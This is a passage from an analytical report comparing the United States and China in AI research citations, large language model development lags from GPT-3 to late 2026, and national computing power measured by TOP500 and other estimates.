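China also trailed in average citations. Field-weighted citation impact divides the number of citations a country's papers received by the world average for papers of the same year, subject and type, so a value of 1.4 means 40 percent more citations than average. China's figure rose from 0.6 in 2012 to 0.9 in 2017, then dropped to 0.8 in 2018, when the number of papers it published jumped by about half. The American figure for 2018 was the country's lowest since 1998.

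The exact values depend on the database, but American papers also scored higher than Chinese ones in Web of Science. Min and colleagues used its data for 2017 to 2021 and found values of 2.5 for American papers and 1.6 for Chinese ones, both well above the world average.

China could match the United States in the number of highly cited papers and still trail on average because it published so many more papers, as the Web of Science figures show. The numbers in brackets are each percentage multiplied by the number of papers.

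| Authors | AI papers, 2017–2021 | In the top 10 percent | In the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, without China | 67,988 | 23.7% (about 16,100) | 4.9% (about 3,300) |
| China, without the United States | 107,112 | 17.0% (about 18,200) | 3.3% (about 3,500) |
| Both countries | 28,428 | 28.5% (about 8,100) | 6.1% (about 1,700) |

An American paper was more likely to be among the most cited, but China had slightly more such papers in total. Min and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided each country's number of top-20-percent papers by the number expected from its output. A country that publishes 80,000 papers would be expected to have 16,000 in the top 20 percent, so if it has 8,000, its score is 0.5. Between 2000 and 2019, China's score rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1, while the American score was almost always above 1.5.

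The totals also don't show differences in subject. According to CSET, China's leading papers clustered in computer vision and in uses of AI for surveillance and industry, while American ones clustered in AI ethics and safety and in new deep learning methods, such as transformers and deep reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error). This fits Zheng's remark about basic theory and is relevant to Crumpler's argument about the long-term, risky research that produces new methods. The United States kept a clearer lead in that kind of research than the count of highly cited papers implies.

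### Can citation counts mislead?

Some critics suspect that Chinese papers rank highly mainly because Chinese researchers cite each other, and the citation data partly support this. CSET found that China's highly cited papers received 35 percent of their citations from outside the country, and that American papers still led in international citations. Min and colleagues looked at all AI papers and found that at least half the citations of Chinese work came from China, while more than half the citations of American work came from abroad.

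However, researchers in both countries cite their compatriots more than anyone else, and China has a very large research community. Min and colleagues think the difference may reflect the audience for Chinese papers more than their quality. The parity of 2019 is therefore good evidence of how much researchers used Chinese work but weaker evidence of its influence outside China, although foreign citations of China's top papers had also risen steadily.

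Citations are also a lagging indicator, as Etzioni told GeekWire, because people have to read a paper, then write and publish their own, before a citation appears. Cady and Etzioni concluded that their results might therefore understate China's rise. This delay matters less in comparisons within a single year, since American and Chinese papers from 2018 had the same amount of time to collect citations. Conference acceptances have no such delay, and on that measure the United States was further ahead.

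Another problem is that companies do not publish all their research, which would tend to hide more American work than Chinese work. According to the AI Index, 3,513 American peer-reviewed AI papers in 2019, or 19.2 percent, had an author at a company, compared with 1,675 Chinese papers, or about 6 percent.

CSET dealt with part of this problem by including preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Company laboratories often released new results this way. A 2019 OpenAI preprint on what happens as models and datasets grow ranked in the top 1 percent of that year's computer science papers by citations. Counting preprints still misses work that companies never released, so the American position in 2020 was probably somewhat stronger than the published record suggests, though paper counts cannot show by how much.

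### How much of the leading research was joint?

Many AI papers were joint work by American and Chinese institutions, so the two countries' totals overlap and don't represent entirely rival work. Cady and Etzioni found that only 5.5 percent of American AI papers also had a Chinese institution behind them, but that figure covers decades of research of every quality. CSET found that joint work made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited papers in 2019.

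The two countries would still have been level in 2019 without the papers they shared. If each had 100 highly cited papers and 24 were shared, each would have 76 of its own. But each country's total does include work done with the other.

CSET's later analysis implies that China had pulled ahead by 2021, with about 1.6 times as many highly cited papers as the United States. Among the top 10 percent of papers by citations, joint US-Chinese papers made up 28 percent of the American total and about 17 percent of the Chinese total. Because the same joint papers count toward both totals, the Chinese total must be larger. CSET also found that much of China's gain on the United States came from papers without foreign co-authors.

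Joint work was more common among highly cited papers than among AI papers in general. It accounted for 28 percent of highly cited American AI papers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions on policy questions, put its share of all American AI papers in 2021 at 15 to 17 percent.

Joint Chinese-American papers drew more citations than either country's separate work. The difference remained when Min and colleagues paired 3,229 joint AI papers with single-country papers from the same year and the same journal or conference, with the same number of authors. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. Matching of this kind cannot rule out that the strongest researchers in each country seek each other out, in which case collaboration itself would explain less of the difference.

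Political tension had not ended this cooperation by 2021. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which CSET runs, found that joint AI papers rose by about 3 percent between 2020 and 2021, and that each country was the other's most frequent foreign partner. But the partnership was becoming more important to the United States than to China. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers 496,577 papers from 1990 to 2021, reports that a growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had declined slightly since 2017. Min and colleagues found that more than 75 percent of joint AI papers after 2018 had a Chinese first author.

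Over a quarter of America's highly cited AI papers in 2021 involved a Chinese partner. A stronger China therefore did not necessarily mean a weaker United States, and a break with China would have put some of the best American work at risk.

### Were the Allen Institute's forecasts right?

In May 2021, Etzioni and Jiangjiang Yang published *China is closing in on the US in AI research*. They now expected China to lead in the top 1 percent of papers in 2023, two years sooner than originally forecast, according to Min and colleagues.

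Cady and Etzioni's forecast that China would catch up in the top 10 percent of papers by 2020 was right about the direction, but later studies disagree about the date. CSET's later analysis put the crossing four years earlier, in 2016. ETO's *The state of global AI research* still showed the United States ahead, with authors on 36 percent of top-10-percent papers compared with China's 31 percent. Although CSET runs ETO, the two counts use different sets of papers, and ETO's leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* used OpenAlex and found China ahead for papers published in 2022. The 2020 date is plausible, but nobody can confirm the exact year.

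The forecast for the top 1 percent is harder to judge. In September 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters to predict this comparison in *How will the ratio of China-authored to U.S.-authored highly cited (top 1%)* (2021), but it cancelled the question in January 2022 because the dataset was no longer available. The two countries were already almost level in the Web of Science figures for 2017 to 2021, and China's output has grown so much since then that it has probably moved ahead. Papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations, so there is no firm answer for that year yet.

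China also gained among the 100 most-cited AI papers, from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. This is a much smaller group than the top 1 percent, which would contain nearly 2,600 of the roughly 258,000 AI papers that Stanford HAI counted worldwide in 2024.

In Hung's data, China produced 20.6 percent of the world's AI papers in 2020 and the United States 18.5 percent. By 2025, China's share had risen to 35.9 percent and the American share had fallen to 12.0 percent. The 2025 figures are provisional and cover only papers whose authors' institutions are known, about half of those in OpenAlex.

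Stanford's AI Index also uses OpenAlex, but it defines AI differently and counts only papers in English. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that the index gave China 17.8 percent of papers for 2024 and the United States 7.3 percent. The Next Web, citing the same index, put China's share at 23.2 percent. Hung's figure for China in 2024 was 33.1 percent, nearly twice CIW's. The method thus still greatly affects China's measured share, but no longer changes which of the two countries ranks higher.

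It is less clear whether Chinese papers now have more influence on average. Hung found that they had averaged more citations than American papers since about 2019. He also compared 11 countries and the European Union on papers in the top quarter by citations, a much looser standard than the top 10 percent. In 2025, China had about 48 percent of these papers and the United States had 13 or 14 percent.

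The Stanford figures differ. In 2024 China received 20.6 percent of all AI citations and the United States 12.6 percent. If these shares are divided by each country's share of papers, as CIW reports them, the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. This suggests that the pattern of 2020 has lasted, with China receiving more citations in total and the United States more per paper.

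China leads in published research, but papers cover less of the work at the strongest American laboratories than they did in 2020. Companies produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the size, training data or training time of several of their largest systems.

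## How far behind were Chinese AI models?

By 2020 China matched the United States on several counts of research papers, but it was well behind in large language models, the systems that soon dominated the field. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and Chinese developers took 11 to 17 months to match it, depending on the measure. The gap has since shrunk to a few months by most estimates, although the strongest public models of late 2026 are still American.

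### What did GPT-3 take to build?

GPT-3 is a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It has 175 billion parameters, or weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using Nvidia V100 chips that Microsoft supplied.

The method of counting that worked for AlexNet works here too, since each token passes through every parameter once:

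175 billion × 300 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, or more than 600,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet.

At this size, GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples, with no further training. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it got 86.4 percent right, 18 percentage points above the previous record.

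In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Fei-Fei Li cited an estimate that the computing cost $5 million to $10 million, and wrote that no American university had ready access to computing on that scale. The cost also constrained OpenAI, where Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data but could not afford to train the model again.

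### The first Chinese answers

GPT-3 was trained mostly on English text, and OpenAI did not offer its service in China. Chinese groups therefore had practical reasons, as well as national pride, to build their own models. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. The table compares the most important early ones with GPT-3. BAAI is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit sponsored by the science ministry and the city of Beijing.

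| Model | Date | Developers | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | Nvidia V100 |
| CPM | December 2020 | Tsinghua University, BAAI | 2.6 billion | 0.7 to 1 × 10²¹ | 64 Nvidia V100 |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Recurrent AI, Peking University, Pengcheng Laboratory | 207 billion | about 6 × 10²² | up to 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 |
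| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | BAAI, with universities and Alibaba | 1.75 trillion | unknown | unknown for the largest model |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | about 4 × 10²³ | 2,128 GPUs |

CPM was the largest Chinese-language model of its day, according to the paper *CPM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2020). Training took two weeks and 20,000 steps, each using 3,072 passages of up to 1,024 tokens. That makes about 63 billion tokens and 10²¹ operations. Ding and Xiao estimate fewer operations, 6.5 × 10²⁰. Based on these two figures, GPT-3 took roughly 300 to 500 times as much compute as CPM.

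PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but probably used only about a fifth as much compute. Ding and Xiao report that the team stopped training after 40 billion tokens. In *PanGu-α* (2021), Zeng, Ren and colleagues explain that they moved half of the chips to other experiments partway through and call their models "under-trained".

The compute figure for PanGu-α is uncertain. The training steps that Zeng and colleagues list would add up to about 400 billion tokens, which would require more compute than GPT-3 used. The smaller figure fits their results better. The full model predicted text only slightly better than their 13-billion-parameter version, and they published few-shot test scores only for the two smaller models.

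Wu Dao 2.0 drew the most attention abroad. Ding and Xiao found that it was a family of separate models, although foreign reporters had reported it as a single model ten times the size of GPT-3. The family included an image generator called CogView, a model for text and images called M6, and a language model, which *CPM-2* (2021) describes. BAAI published no paper that clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders cannot judge what it could do.

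### Why did more parameters not mean a stronger model?

A model's parameters determine how much it can store, but it needs enough training to make use of them. DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, showed this in 2022 by comparing its new Chinchilla model with its earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. The two took nearly the same compute to train, about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but Chinchilla was the stronger model. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used, and PanGu-α is an extreme example.

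Some of the largest Chinese models also used a "mixture of experts" design, in which the network divides many of its parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model takes little compute to train for its size. Alibaba's M6-10T, from October 2021, had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, but Ding and Xiao estimate that training it took about 2 percent as much compute.

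### How many months behind was China in 2021?

One way to measure the lag is to count the months between an American result and the first Chinese system that matched it. PanGu-α passed GPT-3 in parameters after 11 months. Yuan 1.0 passed it in training compute after 17 months, with 4,095 petaflop/s-days against GPT-3's 3,650, according to its developer, the server maker Inspur. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan followed in December 2021 with about the same compute as GPT-3, based on the chips and training time Baidu's researchers reported.

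Compute is the better of the two measures because Brown and colleagues found that their models improved steadily as training compute rose. The best estimate of the lag in 2021 is therefore about a year and a half. If PanGu-α was in fact trained on 400 billion tokens, the lag was 11 months on both measures.

Test results suggest a shorter lag. Ding and Xiao judged that the top Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. They noted that the English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record in July 2021 on SuperGLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks. But developers usually tuned their models for those tasks, while GPT-3's advance was that it could perform tasks without such tuning. Most Chinese models worked only in Chinese, which makes direct comparison difficult.

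American companies continued to increase the computing power they used to train models. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, which took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about eight times as much as GPT-3 and six times as much as Yuan 1.0. By the end of 2022, none of the Chinese models for which Ding and Xiao give a compute figure had come close to that.

### Who built the models?

OpenAI, the American leader, used another company's computers. Of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, 30 listed OpenAI as their only affiliation, and the other also worked at Johns Hopkins University.

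In China, universities and state-backed institutes did much more of the model development. Of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's study, 19 had at least one university or research institute among their developers, and companies built the other 7 on their own. *Large Language Models for Chinese* reports that more than 100 scientists from universities and companies built the first Wu Dao models under BAAI. Ding and Xiao describe this as a change in how the Chinese government pays for research. It had usually given out grants, but it now also funded institutes that brought together researchers, companies and computing power.

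This pattern is evidence against the claim that university access to compute decides which country leads. China trailed even though its universities helped build 13 of the 26 models. The United States led because OpenAI and Microsoft could train GPT-3, which American universities could not have done. The Chinese projects that first reached GPT-3's scale also depended on companies, Inspur and Baidu.

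Public backing did not guarantee enough computing power either. A government-sponsored laboratory helped develop PanGu-α, but its training still stopped early. Companies also cut their plans. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but stopped after 35.

However, Crumpler's argument was about the long-term value of university research, which the contest over GPT-3 was too short to test. One Chinese case supports him, in which a small, publicly backed academic project grew into a leading commercial one. In March 2021, Tsinghua University, BAAI and others released a language model called GLM, which they had trained on 64 chips for two and a half days. A much larger version followed in 2022, with the company Zhipu as a partner. Epoch AI still lists Tsinghua as a co-developer of GLM-4.6, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) released in September 2025, and by mid-2026 the GLM series was among the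 strongest in China.

### Which country builds the most important models?

The United States has produced most of the models that analysts consider notable. In a 2025 count that Pilz and colleagues cite, American companies helped develop 338 of 476 such models, or 71 percent. China's share is larger among recent models. According to Caixin Global (2026), the latest count in Stanford's AI Index credited the United States with 50 notable models and China with 30.

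These counts weight all models equally, regardless of size. Epoch AI's data up to December 2025 show a much wider gap for the largest training runs. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
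| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Grok 4 took roughly 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese run in the table, but their scores differed by only about two points. Chinese developers got far more out of each operation, partly because they could follow methods that American laboratories had already shown to work. Epoch AI regards its compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative, and it has none for most Google and Anthropic models.

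### How has the gap changed since 2023?

Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

For example, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed it four months later, in January 2025. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and the first Chinese model in Epoch AI's data to pass it was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 seven months later, in July 2025.

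DeepSeek-R1 was the closest China had come to matching the best American models. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach only four months earlier, and the newsletter Interconnects attributes R1's success to DeepSeek adopting it faster than many American companies did. According to Business Today (2026), the AI Index found that R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. On Epoch AI's index, however, R1 scored about three points below OpenAI's o1.

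Estimates of the lag can differ by months even for a single model. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, nearly matched GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matched DeepSeek-V3 with the older Claude 3 Opus, a lag of almost ten months.

Many later estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so this is a fair substitute for comparing the two countries. The table includes estimates from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests, and from Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The last row comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind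 Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Estimate | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | to October 2025 | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed, public tests | after January 2025 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed, private tests | after January 2025 | 8–10 months |
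| AI Security Institute | Chinese open and leading closed models | most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AI Security Institute | Chinese open and leading closed models | mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Open models are several months further behind on private tests than on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to a model's general ability, because developers can prepare a model, deliberately or by accident, for questions that anyone can read.

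The lag also depends on the subject. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei's company competes with the Chinese laboratories, but Epoch AI later estimated a similar lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

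The AI Index came to a much stronger conclusion, that the gap had "effectively closed". It expressed the gap as a percentage and reported that the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. But a small percentage can still mean several months of progress. In December 2025 the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index scored 145.3 and the best American one 154.0, a difference of less than 6 percent. Epoch AI found that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so those 8.7 points were equal to seven or eight months.

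### Where does the gap stand in late 2026?

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot had about 300 employees and much less computing power than its American rivals. Some people had attributed earlier Chinese successes to distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, doubted that distillation alone could explain K3's results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

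American companies then pulled ahead again. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models, which accounts for some of the gap. Tom's Hardware expected that tighter chip controls and new defences against distillation could widen the lag to nine months.

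Raschka's figure of 93 days measures how long ago a closed model first reached the Chinese model's level. An 18-point gap can open in that time if closed models improve quickly. The figure does not predict how long Chinese developers will need to reach the present American level, which could be much more than three months. China leads among open models, and Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

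In 2020, Allison and Schmidt expected China to catch up by about 2025 and quickly move ahead. Chinese developers came close on that schedule, and according to the AI Index they have held the lead for short periods, but they have not kept it.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. OpenAI published evidence of this in November 2026, when it released figures on how well its models predict text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to the next model, which OpenAI had not released.

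If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap between released models understates the American lead. If American companies started waiting longer to release models, China would also appear to catch up, even if the two countries' best internal models were as far apart as before. Chinese companies probably have unreleased models too, so adding the age of OpenAI's internal model to Raschka's figure isn't enough to correct it.

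## Which country had more computing power for AI?

The United States probably had more computing power for AI in 2020, but nobody made a reliable count at the time. Estimates of the gap differ, and in one of them China was ahead. Chinese developers took about a year and a half to match the computing power used to train GPT-3, but that delay does not show that China as a whole had less computing power.

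Most people who compared the two countries used TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners submit results on a standard test. Each country ranked ahead of the other by a different measure.

### What did the list of November 2020 show?

China had 212 machines on the list and the United States had 113, according to TOP500 (2020). But the American machines had a higher total speed, 668.7 petaflop/s compared with 564.0, because they were faster on average:

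- United States: 668.7 ÷ 113 ≈ 5.9 petaflop/s per machine
- China: 564.0 ÷ 212 ≈ 2.7 petaflop/s per machine

A machine needed 1.32 petaflop/s to make the list, so the average Chinese entry was only about twice as fast as the slowest machine on it.

Most of the American lead came from two government machines. In TOP500's *November 2020* (2020), Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached 148.6 petaflop/s, and Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 94.6. China's two fastest machines, Sunway TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A, reached 93.0 and 61.4. Without these four machines, the United States would have had 425 petaflop/s and China 410, and the American lead would have been 4 percent instead of 19 percent.

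Castro and McLaughlin note that in 2012 China had 68 machines on the list and the United States had 252. China passed the United States within four years, and a little over two years later it had 100 more machines.

The gap in total speed also narrowed, but only until the end of 2019. The table combines shares published in TOP500 (2019) with shares calculated from the 2020 totals.

| List | American share of total speed | Chinese share | American total ÷ Chinese total |
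|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 1.28 |
| November 2019 | 37.8% | 31.9% | 1.18 |
| November 2020 | 27.5% | 23.2% | 1.19 |

Over the following year each country's total grew by about 7 percent, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Both lost share because Japan had switched on Fugaku, which at 442 petaflop/s was three times as fast as Summit. Japan's share rose from under 8 percent to over 24 percent, and its 34 machines together were faster than China's 212. Because one very large machine can change the order of countries, that order is a poor guide to the computing power available to most of their researchers.

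### Why is TOP500 a poor guide to AI?

The standard test measures speed at a kind of arithmetic that AI developers rarely use. The machine solves a huge set of linear equations, storing each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 digits. Physics simulations need that precision because small errors build up. Neural networks work with less precise numbers, and by the late 2010s developers were moving to 16-bit formats, which keep only three or four digits. AI chips have special circuits that process these shorter numbers many times faster.

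Two machines with similar results on the standard test can therefore differ greatly in their value for AI. Pilz and colleagues compare Fugaku with Eagle, a later Microsoft machine with Nvidia GPUs. Eagle is about 27 percent faster on the test but nearly seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers, because Fugaku has no GPUs or other chips designed for low-precision work.

In November 2020, only 149 of the 500 machines on the list had accelerators, extra chips that speed up calculations, and 140 of those used Nvidia chips. The American machines Summit and Sierra had Nvidia V100 GPUs, the type of chip OpenAI used to train GPT-3, while neither of China's two fastest machines used GPUs. The American lead at the top of the list was therefore probably larger for AI than for the physics simulations that the test imitates.

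TOP500 also published results from a second test, which allows lower precision and is closer to AI work. Fugaku came first in 2020 with 2.0 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 1,000 petaflop/s), followed by Summit with 0.55 and Selene, a machine that Nvidia built for itself, with 0.25. No Chinese machine was in the top three, but Chinese owners may simply not have entered.

Owners decide whether to take part, and many companies don't. Pilz and colleagues explain that the test ties up machines and engineers that a cloud company could use to earn money, and that the results would help its competitors. The list also covers only a small part of the world's computing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, estimated in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) that supercomputers supplied 9 of the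 world's 429 exaflop/s in 2020, or about 2 percent. Servers in ordinary data centres supplied the rest.

China then stopped submitting its supercomputers to the Top500 list, in 2022 according to Pilz and colleagues, or in 2023 according to Reuters in The Express Tribune's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). The United States had sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing centres and their suppliers, often after they announced new machines, and Chinese owners became more secretive. Some American owners don't submit their machines either, including the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*.

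China's count of supercomputers on the TOP500 list fell as new machines pushed older ones off. It had 186 in mid-2021, according to Xinhua's *China's computing industry shows good growth momentum* (2021). By June 2026, it had 30 and the United States had 162, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Taken as a measure of capacity, these counts would suggest that Chinese supercomputing had collapsed.

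China took first place that same month with LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen that reached 2.198 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It uses only Chinese-designed general-purpose processors (CPUs). On the lower-precision test it came fourth with 7.92 exaflop/s, less than half the 16.7 of the American machine El Capitan. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered their machines. LineShine was still first in November 2026, when TOP500 (2026) reported no other large Chinese system.

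### How do researchers count machines built for AI?

Pilz and colleagues tried to fill this gap with the dataset from the first section. They defined an AI supercomputer as a group of AI chips on one campus that, when it started up, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The threshold rises over time, so a machine that qualified in 2019 might be far too small to qualify in 2025.

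The researchers ran automated web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in steps of 12 days. They used a language model to pick out about 2,500 possible systems from more than 20,000 resulting websites, then checked those systems by hand. They added machines from TOP500 that had many GPUs, and systems that developers had mentioned when describing their models. Two analysts searched in Chinese. After removing duplicates, planned systems and doubtful cases, the researchers had 470 systems from which to calculate national shares.

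At the start of 2019 the United States had about 70 percent of the total performance and China about 20 percent. China's share grew to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 percent by March 2025, when the American share was 75 percent.

Pilz and colleagues are not sure that the rise to 40 percent happened. Their data cover so little of the world's capacity that adding or removing a single large machine can change the shares considerably. China's Sunway OceanLight was the most powerful system in their data in June 2021, with about 6 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. They hesitated to include it because its processors work mainly as CPUs. OceanLight made up nearly a third of the Chinese total in the dataset at the end of that year, which was about 19 exaflop/s. Without it, China's share at the start of 2022 would have been about 31 percent.

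There is also evidence that much of the rise was real. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with estimates from IDC, a market research firm, which put China's 16-bit capacity at 75 exaflop/s in 2020 and 155 exaflop/s in 2021. Their data covered 14 percent of IDC's estimate for 2020 and 12 percent for 2021, so the rise in China's share did not come from finding a larger fraction of Chinese machines. If the 40 percent figure is wrong, missing American machines are a more likely cause. Companies rarely publicise hardware they build for their own use, and the dataset includes less than 4 percent of the AI chips Google has made.

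Sales figures also suggest that the increase was real. IDC, Inspur and Tsinghua University assessed computing power in 15 countries in *2021-2022 全球计算力指数评估报告* (IEIT Systems, 2023). They found that Chinese spending on AI servers had grown by 44.5 percent in a year and had passed American spending for the first time. However, Inspur sells AI servers and had an interest in a growing market, and a country that spends more in one year may still own less computing power in total.

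### What did Chinese organisations estimate for 2020?

CAICT reached a very different result from Pilz and colleagues. It counted the servers and AI chips shipped over the previous six years, which it treated as a server's normal working life, and multiplied each year's shipments by the average speed of that year's hardware. It left out personal computers and phones.

By this method, China had 135 of the world's 429 exaflop/s in 2020, or 31 percent. The Hindu, citing the same white paper, reports that the United States was about five percentage points ahead. But China led in AI computing, with 52 percent of the world's capacity to the United States' 19 percent. China's share is consistent with CAICT's totals. CAICT put AI computing at 107 exaflop/s worldwide and at more than 40 percent of China's 135, or more than 54 exaflop/s.

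The estimates disagree partly because CAICT counted every AI chip, even those in small installations that only ran finished models, while Pilz and colleagues counted only sites large enough to train large models. A country with many chips spread over many small sites would do much better in CAICT's count. Because CAICT used shipments, it may also have missed chips that American companies made for their own use and did not sell, such as Google's.

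CAICT's figure for China may also be too high. CAICT measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, in which AI chips typically do at most half as many operations per second as in 16-bit arithmetic. IDC's estimate of 75 exaflop/s for China in 2020 would therefore probably be less than 40 on CAICT's scale, well below CAICT's own 54. CAICT may have overestimated AI capacity in every country, so the shares could still be right, but the white paper is weak evidence that China was ahead.

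In a fourth comparison, from February 2021, IDC and Inspur gave the United States 75 points and China 66 on an index of national computing power, with Japan third at 55 (Sun, 2021, *China, US computing power gap shrinks*). They also found that the gap between the United States and China had narrowed.

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines on TOP500 | November 2020 | 113 | 212 |
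| Total speed on TOP500 | November 2020 | 668.7 petaflop/s | 564.0 petaflop/s |
| Index of IDC and Inspur | 2020 | 75 points | 66 points |
| All computing power (CAICT) | 2020 | about 36% | 31% |
| AI computing power (CAICT) | 2020 | 19% | 52% |
| AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | start of 2019 | about 70% | about 20% |
| AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | start of 2022 | at most 60% | about 40% |
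| AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |

### How sure can anyone be about 2020?

The United States probably had more of the large machines that can train AI models. The data on AI supercomputers show it ahead, its fastest public machines used GPUs while China's did not, and American companies owned a great deal of hardware that the data omit. The main evidence against this is CAICT's estimate, which also includes chips of little use for training.

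The size of the lead is much less certain. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had 3.5 times as much capacity as China at the start of 2019 and at most 1.5 times as much at the start of 2022. The ratio for 2020 was presumably between these, but the data cover so few machines that it could have been higher or lower.

Nearly every source shows China gaining between 2018 and 2022, whether it counted supercomputers, AI servers or all computing power, though the ratio between the two countries is less clear. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) reports that China's total grew by 50 percent in a year to 202 exaflop/s, or 33 percent of the world's, and that its AI capacity grew by 85 percent. Crumpler and others who warned in 2020 that China was catching up were therefore probably right about hardware, although they gave no figures for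 it.

### How has the balance changed since 2022?

China's share of AI supercomputers fell after 2022 even though its capacity kept growing. IDC estimates that Chinese 16-bit capacity rose from 260 exaflop/s in 2022 to 725 in 2024, but American companies expanded much faster. From October 2022, American export controls also kept China from buying the best chips.

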